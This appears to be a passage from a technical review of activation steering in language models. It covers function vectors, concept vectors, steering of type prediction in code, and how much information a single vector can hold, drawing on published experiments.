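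Function vectors worked best when added in the early and middle layers. Their effect dropped sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model, after layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. A vector that promoted words directly should still work near the end, so the drop suggests that layers in the middle have to process the function vector. These layers presumably contain a procedure for finding antonyms, and the vector selects that procedure rather than encoding it.

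Todd and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a function vector can't be a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. Well-known examples of such steps come from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, where adding the same offset can turn many words into related ones. Suppose that adding v_a to the embedding of a word always gave the embedding of its antonym. If w and w′ are antonyms of each other, then

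w + v_a = w′ and w′ + v_a = w

If adding a fixed vector v_a turned a word w into its antonym w′ and also turned w′ back into w, then w + v_a = w′ and w′ + v_a = w. Adding the two equations gives 2v_a = 0, so v_a is zero and w is the same word as w′. A fixed addition therefore can't produce antonyms in both directions, yet one function vector makes GPT-J do so. Another makes it continue "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". The network between the vector and the output must do something more complicated than addition, although task vectors still fail on some two-way mappings.

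Together, these results satisfy the second premise, that directly promoted words don't account for the change, though less clearly for capitals than for antonyms.

### Adding functions together

If a function vector represents a function, it might be possible to build a new function out of old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and naming the capital of the first item (Rome). From these, they built a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

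v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

This works if each vector is the sum of a part for choosing an item and a part for transforming it. The two "first" parts then cancel, as do the two "copy" parts, leaving "last" and "capital".

The table compares three ways of getting a model to do such tasks. Each cell lists, in order, the accuracies in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, with a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task, and with the vector built by addition. The prompts used with the vectors contain no examples.

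| Applied to the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| Capitalise | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |

The most impressive result is for capitals in GPT-J, where the built vector was right nearly twice as often as the model was with examples. On the same task in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, though, the built vector did much worse than the extracted one. The built vector for French failed in all three models. Addition isn't the only problem there, because the extracted vector also failed, even in the largest model, which could do the task with examples.

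Todd and colleagues suggest these combinations can work because the model uses different mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it. Two transformations in a row may be harder to combine. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on such tasks with examples and no steering. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20–100% of the inputs for which it could do both steps separately.

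When the model succeeded, it didn't always go through the intermediate answer. For "give the antonym in Spanish", the English antonym appeared in the decoded activations before the Spanish word, but for "give the birth year of this film's director", Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director. If the model does skip the director, there may be no separate second step for an added vector to trigger.

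### Whether the model needs these heads

Adding a function vector shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but the model might do the task differently when it has examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by removing attention heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had thought were the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came after it, so after "Ms Dursley … Ms" it promotes "Dursley".

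They scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. They then replaced each chosen head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information about the current task while disturbing the model as little as possible. They measured accuracy mostly on tasks they had not used to choose the heads.

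Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads also seemed to reduce accuracy somewhat, but mostly because some of them also scored highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

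In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started as induction heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a simpler skill that helps a model learn the more abstract one.

Most importantly for steering, function vectors come from components the model needs for the same tasks in ordinary use. However, the choice of heads is less settled than these results suggest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose outputs differ most from what they would be on general text. On one task, only 2 of the 10 heads it selected were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning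 Beyond Transformers* (2025), researchers had found function vectors only in transformers as of late 2025.

### The same concept in a multiple-choice question

The 20 layouts that Todd and colleagues tried differ mainly in labels and punctuation. In all of them, the model is given a word and writes the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the format more in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They wrote prompts for seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept had prompts in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion.

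Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. By this measure, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model, even though the prompts covered all seven concepts. The question format therefore affects the direction of a function vector far more than the concept does.

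Opiełka and colleagues take this to mean that function vectors don't contain a representation of the concept that is the same in every format, at least not one that simple linear methods can find. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose that the first two numbers in a vector represent the format, and the last two represent the concept:

- antonym, open-ended: (10, 0, 3, 0)
- antonym, multiple-choice: (0, 10, 3, 0)
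- synonym, open-ended: (10, 0, 0, 3)

The two antonym vectors represent the concept identically but have a similarity of only 9/109, or 0.08. The two open-ended vectors represent different concepts but have a similarity of 100/109, or 0.92. These values resemble those in the study. Subtracting the average vector for each format would recover the part that the antonym vectors share, so low similarity shows only that the format accounts for most of the vector.

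Another of their experiments suggests that a shared part does exist. They took the average output of a single head on multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open-ended English prompts with uninformative examples. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the other direction, the increase was only 0.02, so multiple-choice questions may need something that the open-ended vectors don't contain.

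Subtraction may also help. In the general-text comparison described in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, a vector made from the raw outputs of the heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method scored 0.27. Using only the difference from those heads' expected outputs raised the score to 0.40. But this result comes from a single task, and the subtraction removed what was typical of general text, not of a question format.

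### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of 1,050 prompts. They checked how well these similarities matched an ideal pattern in which pairs with the same concept score 1 and all other pairs score 0, whatever the format. They then summed the outputs of the best-matching heads and called the result a concept vector.

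These heads are mostly different from the ones in function vectors. The table shows how many heads appear in both lists when each list contains the top K. The last column is the number of heads that two random lists of 100 would share on average, which is 100² divided by the number of heads in the model.

| Model | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | Chance, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
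| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The top few heads hardly overlap. The longer lists share several times more heads than they would by chance, so the two groups are somewhat related. The steering vectors in the study used only the top one to five heads, where the separation is clearest.

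To compare how the vectors steer, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts with three examples of one concept, then two English-to-French translations, then a new English word. The models normally continued with a translation, and the vector was supposed to make them return to the first concept. After one such prompt ending in "salty →", the larger Llama model gave a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest changes after adding an antonym vector, in percentage points.

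| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French for "sugary" and "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts kept the concept but switched the answer to French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start writing an option in brackets and hardly promoted "sweet". The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever prompt format it came from.

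In a follow-up experiment, Opiełka and colleagues made the mixed prompts Spanish, with Spanish antonyms followed by translations into English. A concept vector from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym. This suggests that the vector represents the concept of an antonym, not just English antonyms, and that the prompt determines the language.

Concept vectors, however, generally had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a task the prompt has already suggested, whereas a function vector can make the model start one. Inserting the outputs of single heads into prompts with uninformative examples also consistently identified function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads, even when the outputs came from prompts in a different format.

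Function vectors therefore satisfy only part of the third premise, that the effect survives a change of wording, format or language. In GPT-J, they keep much of their effect when the labels change or when the task appears in an ordinary English sentence. A vector from French prompts can still carry the concept of an antonym, but it also pushes the model towards French, and a vector from multiple-choice prompts can lose its useful effect altogether. Concept vectors are much more robust to these changes, but they barely meet the first premise, because they can't make a model carry out a function that its prompt doesn't already demonstrate.

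## Vectors for predicting types in code

For a function such as "give the antonym", the model needs only one word from the prompt to find the answer, but a variable's type can depend on every line of code that uses the variable. Code also allows a stricter test of whether a vector captures only surface features, because a researcher can rename every variable in a program and know that the program still works the same way. It is harder to be sure that two English sentences mean exactly the same thing.

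### Gradual typing and type prediction

Python lets programmers leave types out, as in this function:

```
def greet(name, times):
    line = "Hello, " + name
    return line * times
```

A reader can work out the types from the other two lines. Python can join "Hello, " only to other text, so `name` must be text (`str`). Multiplying text by a number repeats it, so `times` must be a whole number (`int`). The programmer can state these types by writing `name: str` and `times: int` in the first line. A type-checker, which looks for contradictions between types without running the program, will then report an error if another line calls `greet("Ann", "twice")`.

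Python and TypeScript (JavaScript with types) are gradually typed languages, meaning that a program can have type annotations on some variables but not others. In type prediction, a model receives a partly typed program and predicts the type of a variable that has no annotation. The prediction succeeds if the program still passes the type-checker with the predicted type inserted. The type `Any` always passes, but it permits every value and so gives no information about the variable. The difficulty is predicting a type that is precise and also consistent with the rest of the program.

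Language models predict types well, but they may rely too much on variable names. A model could guess that `times` is a whole number because variables with that name usually are, without considering what the function does with it.

### Making a model err without changing the program

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs*, looked for a vector that corrects wrong type predictions. They used StarCoderBase, a family of models trained on code, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. These models can fill a gap in the middle of a file, which matters because the evidence for a variable's type often comes after the annotation. The procedure has four steps:

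1. Take a real program from GitHub and hide one of its type annotations. Keep the program if the model predicts the hidden type correctly.
2. Edit the program without changing what it does. The possible edits are renaming a variable, renaming a type that the programmer defined, giving a built-in type a new name, and deleting other annotations.
3. Repeat until the model predicts a wrong type. If it never does, discard the program.
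4. Record the activations at the last token before the prediction, and compute the difference in means between the original and the edited programs at each layer.

In one pair, the original program had an argument called `config`, which the model correctly identified as a `dict` (a table of keys and values). After Lucchetti and Guha renamed it `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type that doesn't exist. The program did contain a class called `RepositoryBackend`, so the model may have copied part of that name.

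### Results on unseen programs

Lucchetti and Guha tested the vectors on programs they hadn't used to make them. They included only programs that the model had gotten wrong without steering, so its accuracy without the vector is 0. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of errors that the vector corrected, followed by the percentage that a random vector corrected.

| Edit | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
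|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Rename variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| Remove annotations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 / 13 | 49 / 9 | 56 / 10 | 36 / 5 |
| All edits | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

The vector works very well when types are renamed but much less well when variables are. In the smaller model, on TypeScript programs with renamed variables, it corrected only 3 percentage points more errors than a random vector did. With 539 test programs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

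The vectors worked about as well on new programs as on the programs used to build them. For renamed types in Python, the 1-billion-parameter model's vector corrected 89% of the errors in the original programs and 90% of those in new ones.

Lucchetti and Guha also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types. Within one pass through the data, the fine-tuned model matched the steered model on the held-out programs, and they conclude that steering is about as effective as fine-tuning. They regard fine-tuning on a narrow task as an upper limit on performance, so this is an impressive result for a vector that requires no training. But the comparison covers only renamed types, the edit on which steering works best, so it doesn't show that steering would match fine-tuning on renamed variables, where steering leaves about three quarters of the errors uncorrected.

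### Transfer between Python and TypeScript

A vector made from TypeScript programs corrected 85% of the smaller model's errors on Python programs with renamed types, compared with 90% for the Python vector. The Python vector corrected 77% of the errors on TypeScript, compared with 75% for the TypeScript vector. The two languages write functions differently and use different names for basic types (such as `str` and `string`), so the vectors can't depend much on the syntax of either.

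For some of the other edits, the transferred vectors were less effective than Lucchetti and Guha suggest when they describe them as nearly as effective in general. With all edits combined, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% of the errors on Python, compared with 36% for the Python vector and 16% for a random one, so its advantage over the random vector was only about half the Python vector's. On TypeScript programs with renamed variables, the Python vector corrected 20% of the errors, fewer than the random vector did.

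*What, Where, and How* (2026) provides independent evidence that models share some machinery between programming languages. It finds that a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each use some neurons for type definitions in both Python and Rust. The shared machinery is not necessarily very abstract, though. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) decoded the intermediate layers of two Llama-based models as they translated code between programming languages, and often found English words and programming keywords.

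### Whether the vector encodes the task

Lucchetti and Guha infer that the vector moves the model towards a general mechanism for predicting types, rather than representing a particular type such as `str`. They are almost certainly right that it doesn't represent a particular type. They allowed each type to appear at most 25 times in a dataset, and the Python test for renamed types contained 484 programs. A vector that always made the model write `str` would have produced the correct type in at most 25 programs, or about 5%, whereas the real vector did so in 90%.

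This calculation doesn't rule out another version of the promoted-words explanation, in which the vector makes the names of all real types more probable. If the model gave `Repository` a probability of 40% and `dict` 35%, such a vector would put `dict` first without helping the model work out which real type was correct. But the best layers for steering are evidence against this explanation, as they were for function vectors. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025), a later version of the study with five models, found that steering worked best in the later middle layers of every model, rather than near the end.

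It is less clear what the vector activates. In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha suggest that the model errs because it fails to recognise the task as type prediction. But `Repository` is a guess at a type, though a bad one, and many of the wrong answers in the later study were also types, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written the more specific `Config`. So the model often did treat the task as type prediction. The 2025 version proposes a more plausible explanation, that the model has a robust mechanism for predicting types which fails to activate on strange-looking programs.

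The weak result for renamed variables also counts against this account. If the vector activated a mechanism that infers types from how a program uses its variables, it should help most when the variables' names no longer indicate their types, but that is where it helped least. It did best on programs with renamed types, which kept their informative variable names. The vector may therefore restore a mechanism that relies heavily on names.

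Lucchetti and Guha have a partial reply. They count a prediction as correct only if it matches the programmer's annotation, although a different type may also pass the type-checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer errors where more of the "wrong" predictions already passed the type-checker (r = −0.69). They conclude that the vector enables type prediction but doesn't make the predicted types more precise. So in some of the apparent failures, the model gave an acceptable but vague type, and steering didn't change it. The correlation doesn't show how much of the weakness on renamed variables comes from vague answers and how much from a reliance on names. Separate results for the predictions that failed the type-checker would help.

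Other research suggests that models rely on names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), Shen, Xi and colleagues found that models generally did worse on code-comprehension tasks as names became less informative or misleading. When names were misleading, the models' answers often followed the meaning the names suggested. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning removed the problem. Lucchetti and Guha's new names were arbitrary rather than misleading. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that misleading names are often more harmful than arbitrary ones. Misleading names, such as `count` for a piece of text, would therefore be a harder test for the vector.

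### Selection, small models and several layers

The test programs are also an unusual sample, because they include only those where the model predicted the hidden type correctly before the edits and wrongly after them. The vector therefore restored an ability that the model had already shown on nearly the same program. The results don't show whether steering would help with types that the model couldn't predict in the first place.

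Most of the models had probably seen the original programs in training, as Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge, but the edited programs were new to them. The difference in means might therefore partly reflect familiarity with the text, and adding it could help the model recall the original annotation instead of working it out. Testing on the held-out programs can't rule this out because they come from the same sources, but testing on programs written after the models' training ended could.

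The model got every test program wrong without steering, so the results also don't show how often the vector would spoil a correct prediction. This can be a serious problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for directions related to whether a program works. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the direction that was active more often for problems that Gemma 2 2B solved than for those it failed, and added it while the model wrote solutions to short Python exercises. This corrected 4% of the wrong programs but broke 15% of the correct ones.

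Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the model is likely to be wrong. However, their best directions for predicting errors distinguished faulty programs from working ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. The direction they steered with may also not represent correctness. When they removed it from the model's weights, 84% of the previously correct programs no longer worked, compared with 19% when they removed a control direction. The model still wrote relevant comments but often no code, as one would expect if the direction were needed for writing code at all.

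Lucchetti and Guha used small models, and the later study added Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, so none has more than about 7 billion parameters. The results hold across this range. On TypeScript, steering corrected 50–60% of the errors when all the edits were allowed, and up to 80% for renamed types. It nearly always beat a prompt with two worked examples, but the vector was built from hundreds of pairs. The comparison also used the best layers for steering, which, with only 100 test programs, favours layers that did well by chance.

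In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding a vector at one layer worked about as well as adding vectors at five adjacent layers for renaming types, but five layers worked much better for deleting annotations, a harder edit. Lucchetti and Guha argue that the model refines its prediction over several layers, so the correction has to be spread over them as well. Another possibility is that the five vectors add up to a stronger intervention, since the residual stream carries each one forward and vectors for adjacent layers probably point in similar directions. Comparing five layers with one layer at a larger α would help to separate the two explanations.

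### Where the answer for each variable comes from

Like a truthfulness vector, the vector for types does not contain the answer to any particular question. On `greet`, a researcher would add the same vector at the gap after `name`, where the answer is `str`, and at the gap after `times`, where the answer is `int`. The Python vector for renamed types is also an average over 1,413 pairs, with at most 25 of any one type, so it combines at least 57 types.

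If the vector only helps the model use type information it has already computed, each variable's type should already be present in the model's activations. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested this in *TypeProbe* with linear probes on SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama 7B. They generated programs in Java and in Python with and without type annotations. Each program defined two functions that took different types of input, and the model had to fill in which one to call on a given variable. From the activation at the gap, the probe predicted which of eight types the variable had: text, true-or-false values, whole numbers, decimals or a list of any one of these.

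In Python without type annotations, probes in the middle layers identified the type about 97% of the time in both models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Probes trained on this code also worked on Java, with about 86% accuracy in SantaCoder and 60% in CodeLlama. Gorgone and Carcassi then gave every variable a name that suggested the wrong type. Accuracy in Python without annotations fell to about 88% in SantaCoder and 73% in CodeLlama, so the names interfered, but the probes still identified most types correctly.

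The type of the variable is easier to find in these programs than in most real ones. In Gorgone and Carcassi's untyped example, the line before the call sets the variable to 30328, so the model only has to connect the variable with a nearby number. The probes did much worse on the type of value that the call would return, which takes another step to work out. In Python without annotations, their accuracy on this was only about 56% in CodeLlama and 52% in SantaCoder, and they could hardly identify the right function to call. The models therefore seem to keep track of a type much better when it is visible in the code than when they have to infer it.

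Gorgone and Carcassi did not steer the models, and they say their probes can't prove that the models use this information. But their evidence fits reasonably well with Lucchetti and Guha's. Activations at the gap contain the types of particular variables, and a vector added there can change whether the model predicts the right type.

### Vectors for other properties of programs

Other vectors for code target more superficial properties, such as the choice of language or library. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used difference in means to find vectors that steer models toward Python or C++, or toward one library in a pair such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. They tested the vectors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts that mentioned neither option. In CodeGemma 7B, the vector often determined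 the choice almost completely. The vectors also often worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite choice, though less well for rarely used libraries.

These strong effects are only weak evidence that a vector can capture a complex concept. To switch a program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, a vector might only need to promote the word "torch" in the opening line, because the model would then continue with PyTorch code. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge which library each program used, and they note that this doesn't fully measure whether the code was correct. In type prediction, promoting one word would fail on nearly all the test programs.

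*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) targets a more abstract property, code security. It builds one vector from Python examples and adds it at a single layer when models write in any programming language. This relies on the kind of transfer Lucchetti and Guha found between Python and TypeScript, which was good for some edits and poor for others.

A vector can also carry over unwanted features of the programming language it came from. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) moves a model's internal state for a programming strategy, such as iteration (repeating a step in a loop), from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another. The result is often identical to the program the model writes when asked for that strategy directly. But in one case, a state taken from Haskell made the model write Java iteration in a style typical of Haskell.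 Averaging the state over several languages removes such traces, although the averaged state works less well than one from the same context. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors involve a similar trade-off between generality and strength.

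## How many bits a vector can hold

Inferring types and finding antonyms are complicated procedures. Whether a vector of a few thousand numbers can contain either one depends on how much information the vector can hold and how much the task requires.

Information is usually measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of two takes 1 bit and picking one of eight takes 3.

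### Storage, capacity and content

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it takes up 65,536 bits of storage. A model can't use all of them, because it doesn't respond to every tiny difference between two vectors. The capacity of a vector is the number of bits the model can recover from it, such as by writing out a text that the vector encodes. A particular vector may contain much less information than its capacity allows. For example, a vector that only makes text more positive takes up as much storage as one that encodes a whole page.

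Researchers can measure a vector's capacity by making a model reproduce texts exactly. If the model always starts from the same prompt and never chooses at random, it can write different texts only when it receives different vectors. So if each of N texts has a vector that produces it, the capacity is at least log₂ N bits.

### Reproducing sentences exactly

In an early experiment of this kind, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019, *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*) trained LSTMs on news, froze each network, and searched for a vector that made the network write a chosen sentence. In the largest network, vectors with 4,096 numbers, the size of the network's whole internal state, recovered 99% of the tokens in ordinary sentences. Vectors with 1,024 numbers recovered 67.5%, and vectors with 128 recovered 12.5%.

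Ordinary sentences are a poor measure of capacity, though, because the network can predict much of them without the vector. The researchers therefore also tested sequences of tokens drawn at random from the network's vocabulary of 20,234. Subramani reports in his 2026 review that the largest network reproduced such sequences of up to 28 tokens nearly perfectly. Each random token takes log₂ 20,234 ≈ 14.3 bits to specify, so 28 of them take about 400 bits. If the vector again had 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.1 bits per number. An ordinary sentence of 28 tokens would take about 157 bits, since the network's perplexity on new text from the same source was about 49, or 5.6 bits per token.

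The LSTM received the vector again at every step, so it didn't have to retain the 400 bits while it wrote. Subramani and colleagues gave GPT-2 a harder test. They added the vector only once, at the first position, so every later position had to get the information through attention heads. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases and gives 100 to an exact copy. On 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, a vector added at layer 6 of 12 scored 99.8.

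The choice of layer mattered a great deal. When Subramani and colleagues added a vector just before the output scores, it scored only 6.7, even though they added it at every step. A vector added there can only promote the same words each time, so it can't put the words of a sentence in order. The successful vectors must therefore have relied on the later layers, as function vectors do.

Shorter vectors did worse here too. With 384 numbers instead of GPT-2's full 768, the score fell from 100 to 83, and with 192 it fell to 43. Random tokens were harder to recover than shuffled sentences, which were harder than normal ones. So the vectors supplied what GPT-2 couldn't predict, rather than storing the words on their own.

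### A long text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in newer models. They placed one vector before a text, as though it were an extra token, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model predicted the text as well as possible. They then looked for the longest text on which the model got at least 99% of the tokens right.

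They also measured capacity in bits. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the token costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a probability of 1 costs nothing. The total cost of a text is its cross-entropy, and the information gain is

C = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

For example, if a text takes 500 bits to encode without the vector and 20 bits with it, the vector has supplied 480 bits. The table gives the longest text in tokens and the average information gain in bits. The books come from Project Gutenberg, and the random texts consist of words drawn from a list of 100,000.

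| Model | Numbers in the vector | Books | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 tokens, 396 bits | 65 tokens, 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 tokens, 793 bits | 139 tokens, 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 tokens, 2,120 bits | 316 tokens, 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits | 792 tokens, 4,541 bits |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector could hold only half as many tokens of random words as of books, but the information gain was nearly the same. The limit is therefore on the uncertainty in a text rather than its length. Each model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy was below that model's threshold. Results for fan fiction published after October 2024 were almost the same as for the books, so memorization of training texts alone does not explain them.

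Capacity also depends on the model that uses the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Llama recovered over two and a half times as many bits from them. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, 4,866 bits is only about 1.2 bits per number, or 7% of the bits used to store the vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one.

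*Memory Tokens* (2025) independently confirms the effect, reproducing texts of about 200 tokens perfectly from one trained vector. But the figure of 1,568 tokens comes from a test in which Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, so one mistake couldn't lead to others. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and let Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output. Average accuracy fell from 99.96% to about 40%, because the few errors tended to be in the first two tokens, and an early error usually made everything after it wrong.

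Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time, continuing only while the model could reproduce all of it. By this stricter standard, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B held an average of 1,438 tokens, with an information gain of about 4,400 bits. The original capacity estimate was therefore roughly right, although many of the original vectors couldn't reproduce their texts in practice.

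They also cut models down to their first few layers, with a little retraining to repair the damage. Qwen3-8B could recover 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The layers seem to unpack the text from the vector, so capacity depends on the layers as well as the vector.

### Why a stored text is not a steering vector

Each of these input vectors has a position to itself, and the model can attend to it from every later position, at every layer. A steering vector is added to an activation that the model is already using, so it can disrupt information that the model needs. But input vectors aren't always more powerful. In GPT-2, a single input vector scored 81.7 on recovering sentences from books, and even 50 of them did slightly worse than a single steering vector added in the middle layers. The figure of 4,866 bits may therefore not apply directly to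 steering vectors in Llama.

A more important difference is that each of these vectors had to work for only one text. A vector for truthfulness or type prediction has to work on inputs the researcher hasn't seen, and must leave the model able to process them. Tarasov and colleagues found that their vectors badly impair that ability. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41% when they placed a vector encoding the opening text before that same text. On written answers to exam questions, accuracy fell nearly to zero, although a random vector did almost no harm.

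They traced this damage to the early layers. When they stopped the model from attending to the vector in the first several layers, its accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but it could no longer reproduce the text. The model needs the early layers to decode the vector, and this decoding disrupts its performance on other tasks. So a vector can contain a full description of a concept without enabling the model to apply that description, and measurements of exact recovery are better read as an upper limit on the vector's useful content.

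High capacity also makes trained vectors harder to test. The newer version of TruthfulQA has roughly 800 questions with two options each, so about 800 bits would be enough to encode all the correct answers. By Kuratov and colleagues' measure, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B can hold more than five times that. A steering vector may still be unable to store the answers in a form the model could look up question by question. But researchers can't rule out memorisation by arguing that one vector is too small, so they have to test trained vectors on new questions.

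### What averaging removes

An extracted vector has the same storage size as a trained one, but averaging removes most of the details of individual prompts. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part that all the examples share and a part specific to its own prompt. If the specific parts have length s and point in unrelated directions, their average over n prompts has a length of about

s / √n

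Averaging over 100 prompts shrinks the specific part to a tenth of its original length and leaves the shared part unchanged. Lucchetti and Guha built their vector for renamed types in Python by averaging differences over 1,413 pairs of programs, which would shrink the specific parts by a factor of about 38.

A single activation contains a good deal of information about its prompt. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a small network to convert the activation at a prompt's last token into an input from which Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct the prompt. Word overlap with the original, measured by ROUGE-1 (where 1 is a complete match), was about 0.60 for prompts of 8 tokens and 0.36 for prompts of 64. The reconstructions preserved the general topic much better than the wording. The activation may contain more than these scores suggest, because they also depend on how well the network could decode it. Most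 of this information is unwanted in a steering vector, and averaging over many prompts largely removes it.

The experiments on GPT-2 show the same effect with trained vectors. Subramani and colleagues trained eight vectors for the same sentence from different random starting points, and the average of the eight still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.4. Their sentiment vector, the difference between vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, didn't encode any one review. Adding it at a strength of 1.5 to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" gave "the desserts were very tasty". The information about desserts came from the original sentence's vector.

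Averaging two vectors that encode the same text doesn't always produce a vector that encodes it. Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same text, but theirs were scattered widely, and every path they checked between two of them contained vectors that produced errors. Apparently, a vector trained for exact recovery can depend on details that are lost when it is averaged with another solution. Extracted vectors avoid this problem because they keep only what works as a sum of many examples, but for the same reason they can't hold a long text.

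None of these experiments measures how many bits an extracted vector contains. The vector must usually contain more than the concept, since averaging also preserves the format of the prompts. Still, a vector doesn't need thousands of bits to have a complex effect, as long as the model has already learned to produce that effect.

### Selecting a procedure or specifying one

Todd and colleagues made function vectors for 40 tasks. If the tasks are equally likely, choosing one of them takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. This is the same whether the task is capitalising a word or translating it into French, because the bits only have to distinguish it from the other 39. Similarly, a kitchen can prepare dish number 17 from a menu even though the number doesn't contain the recipe.

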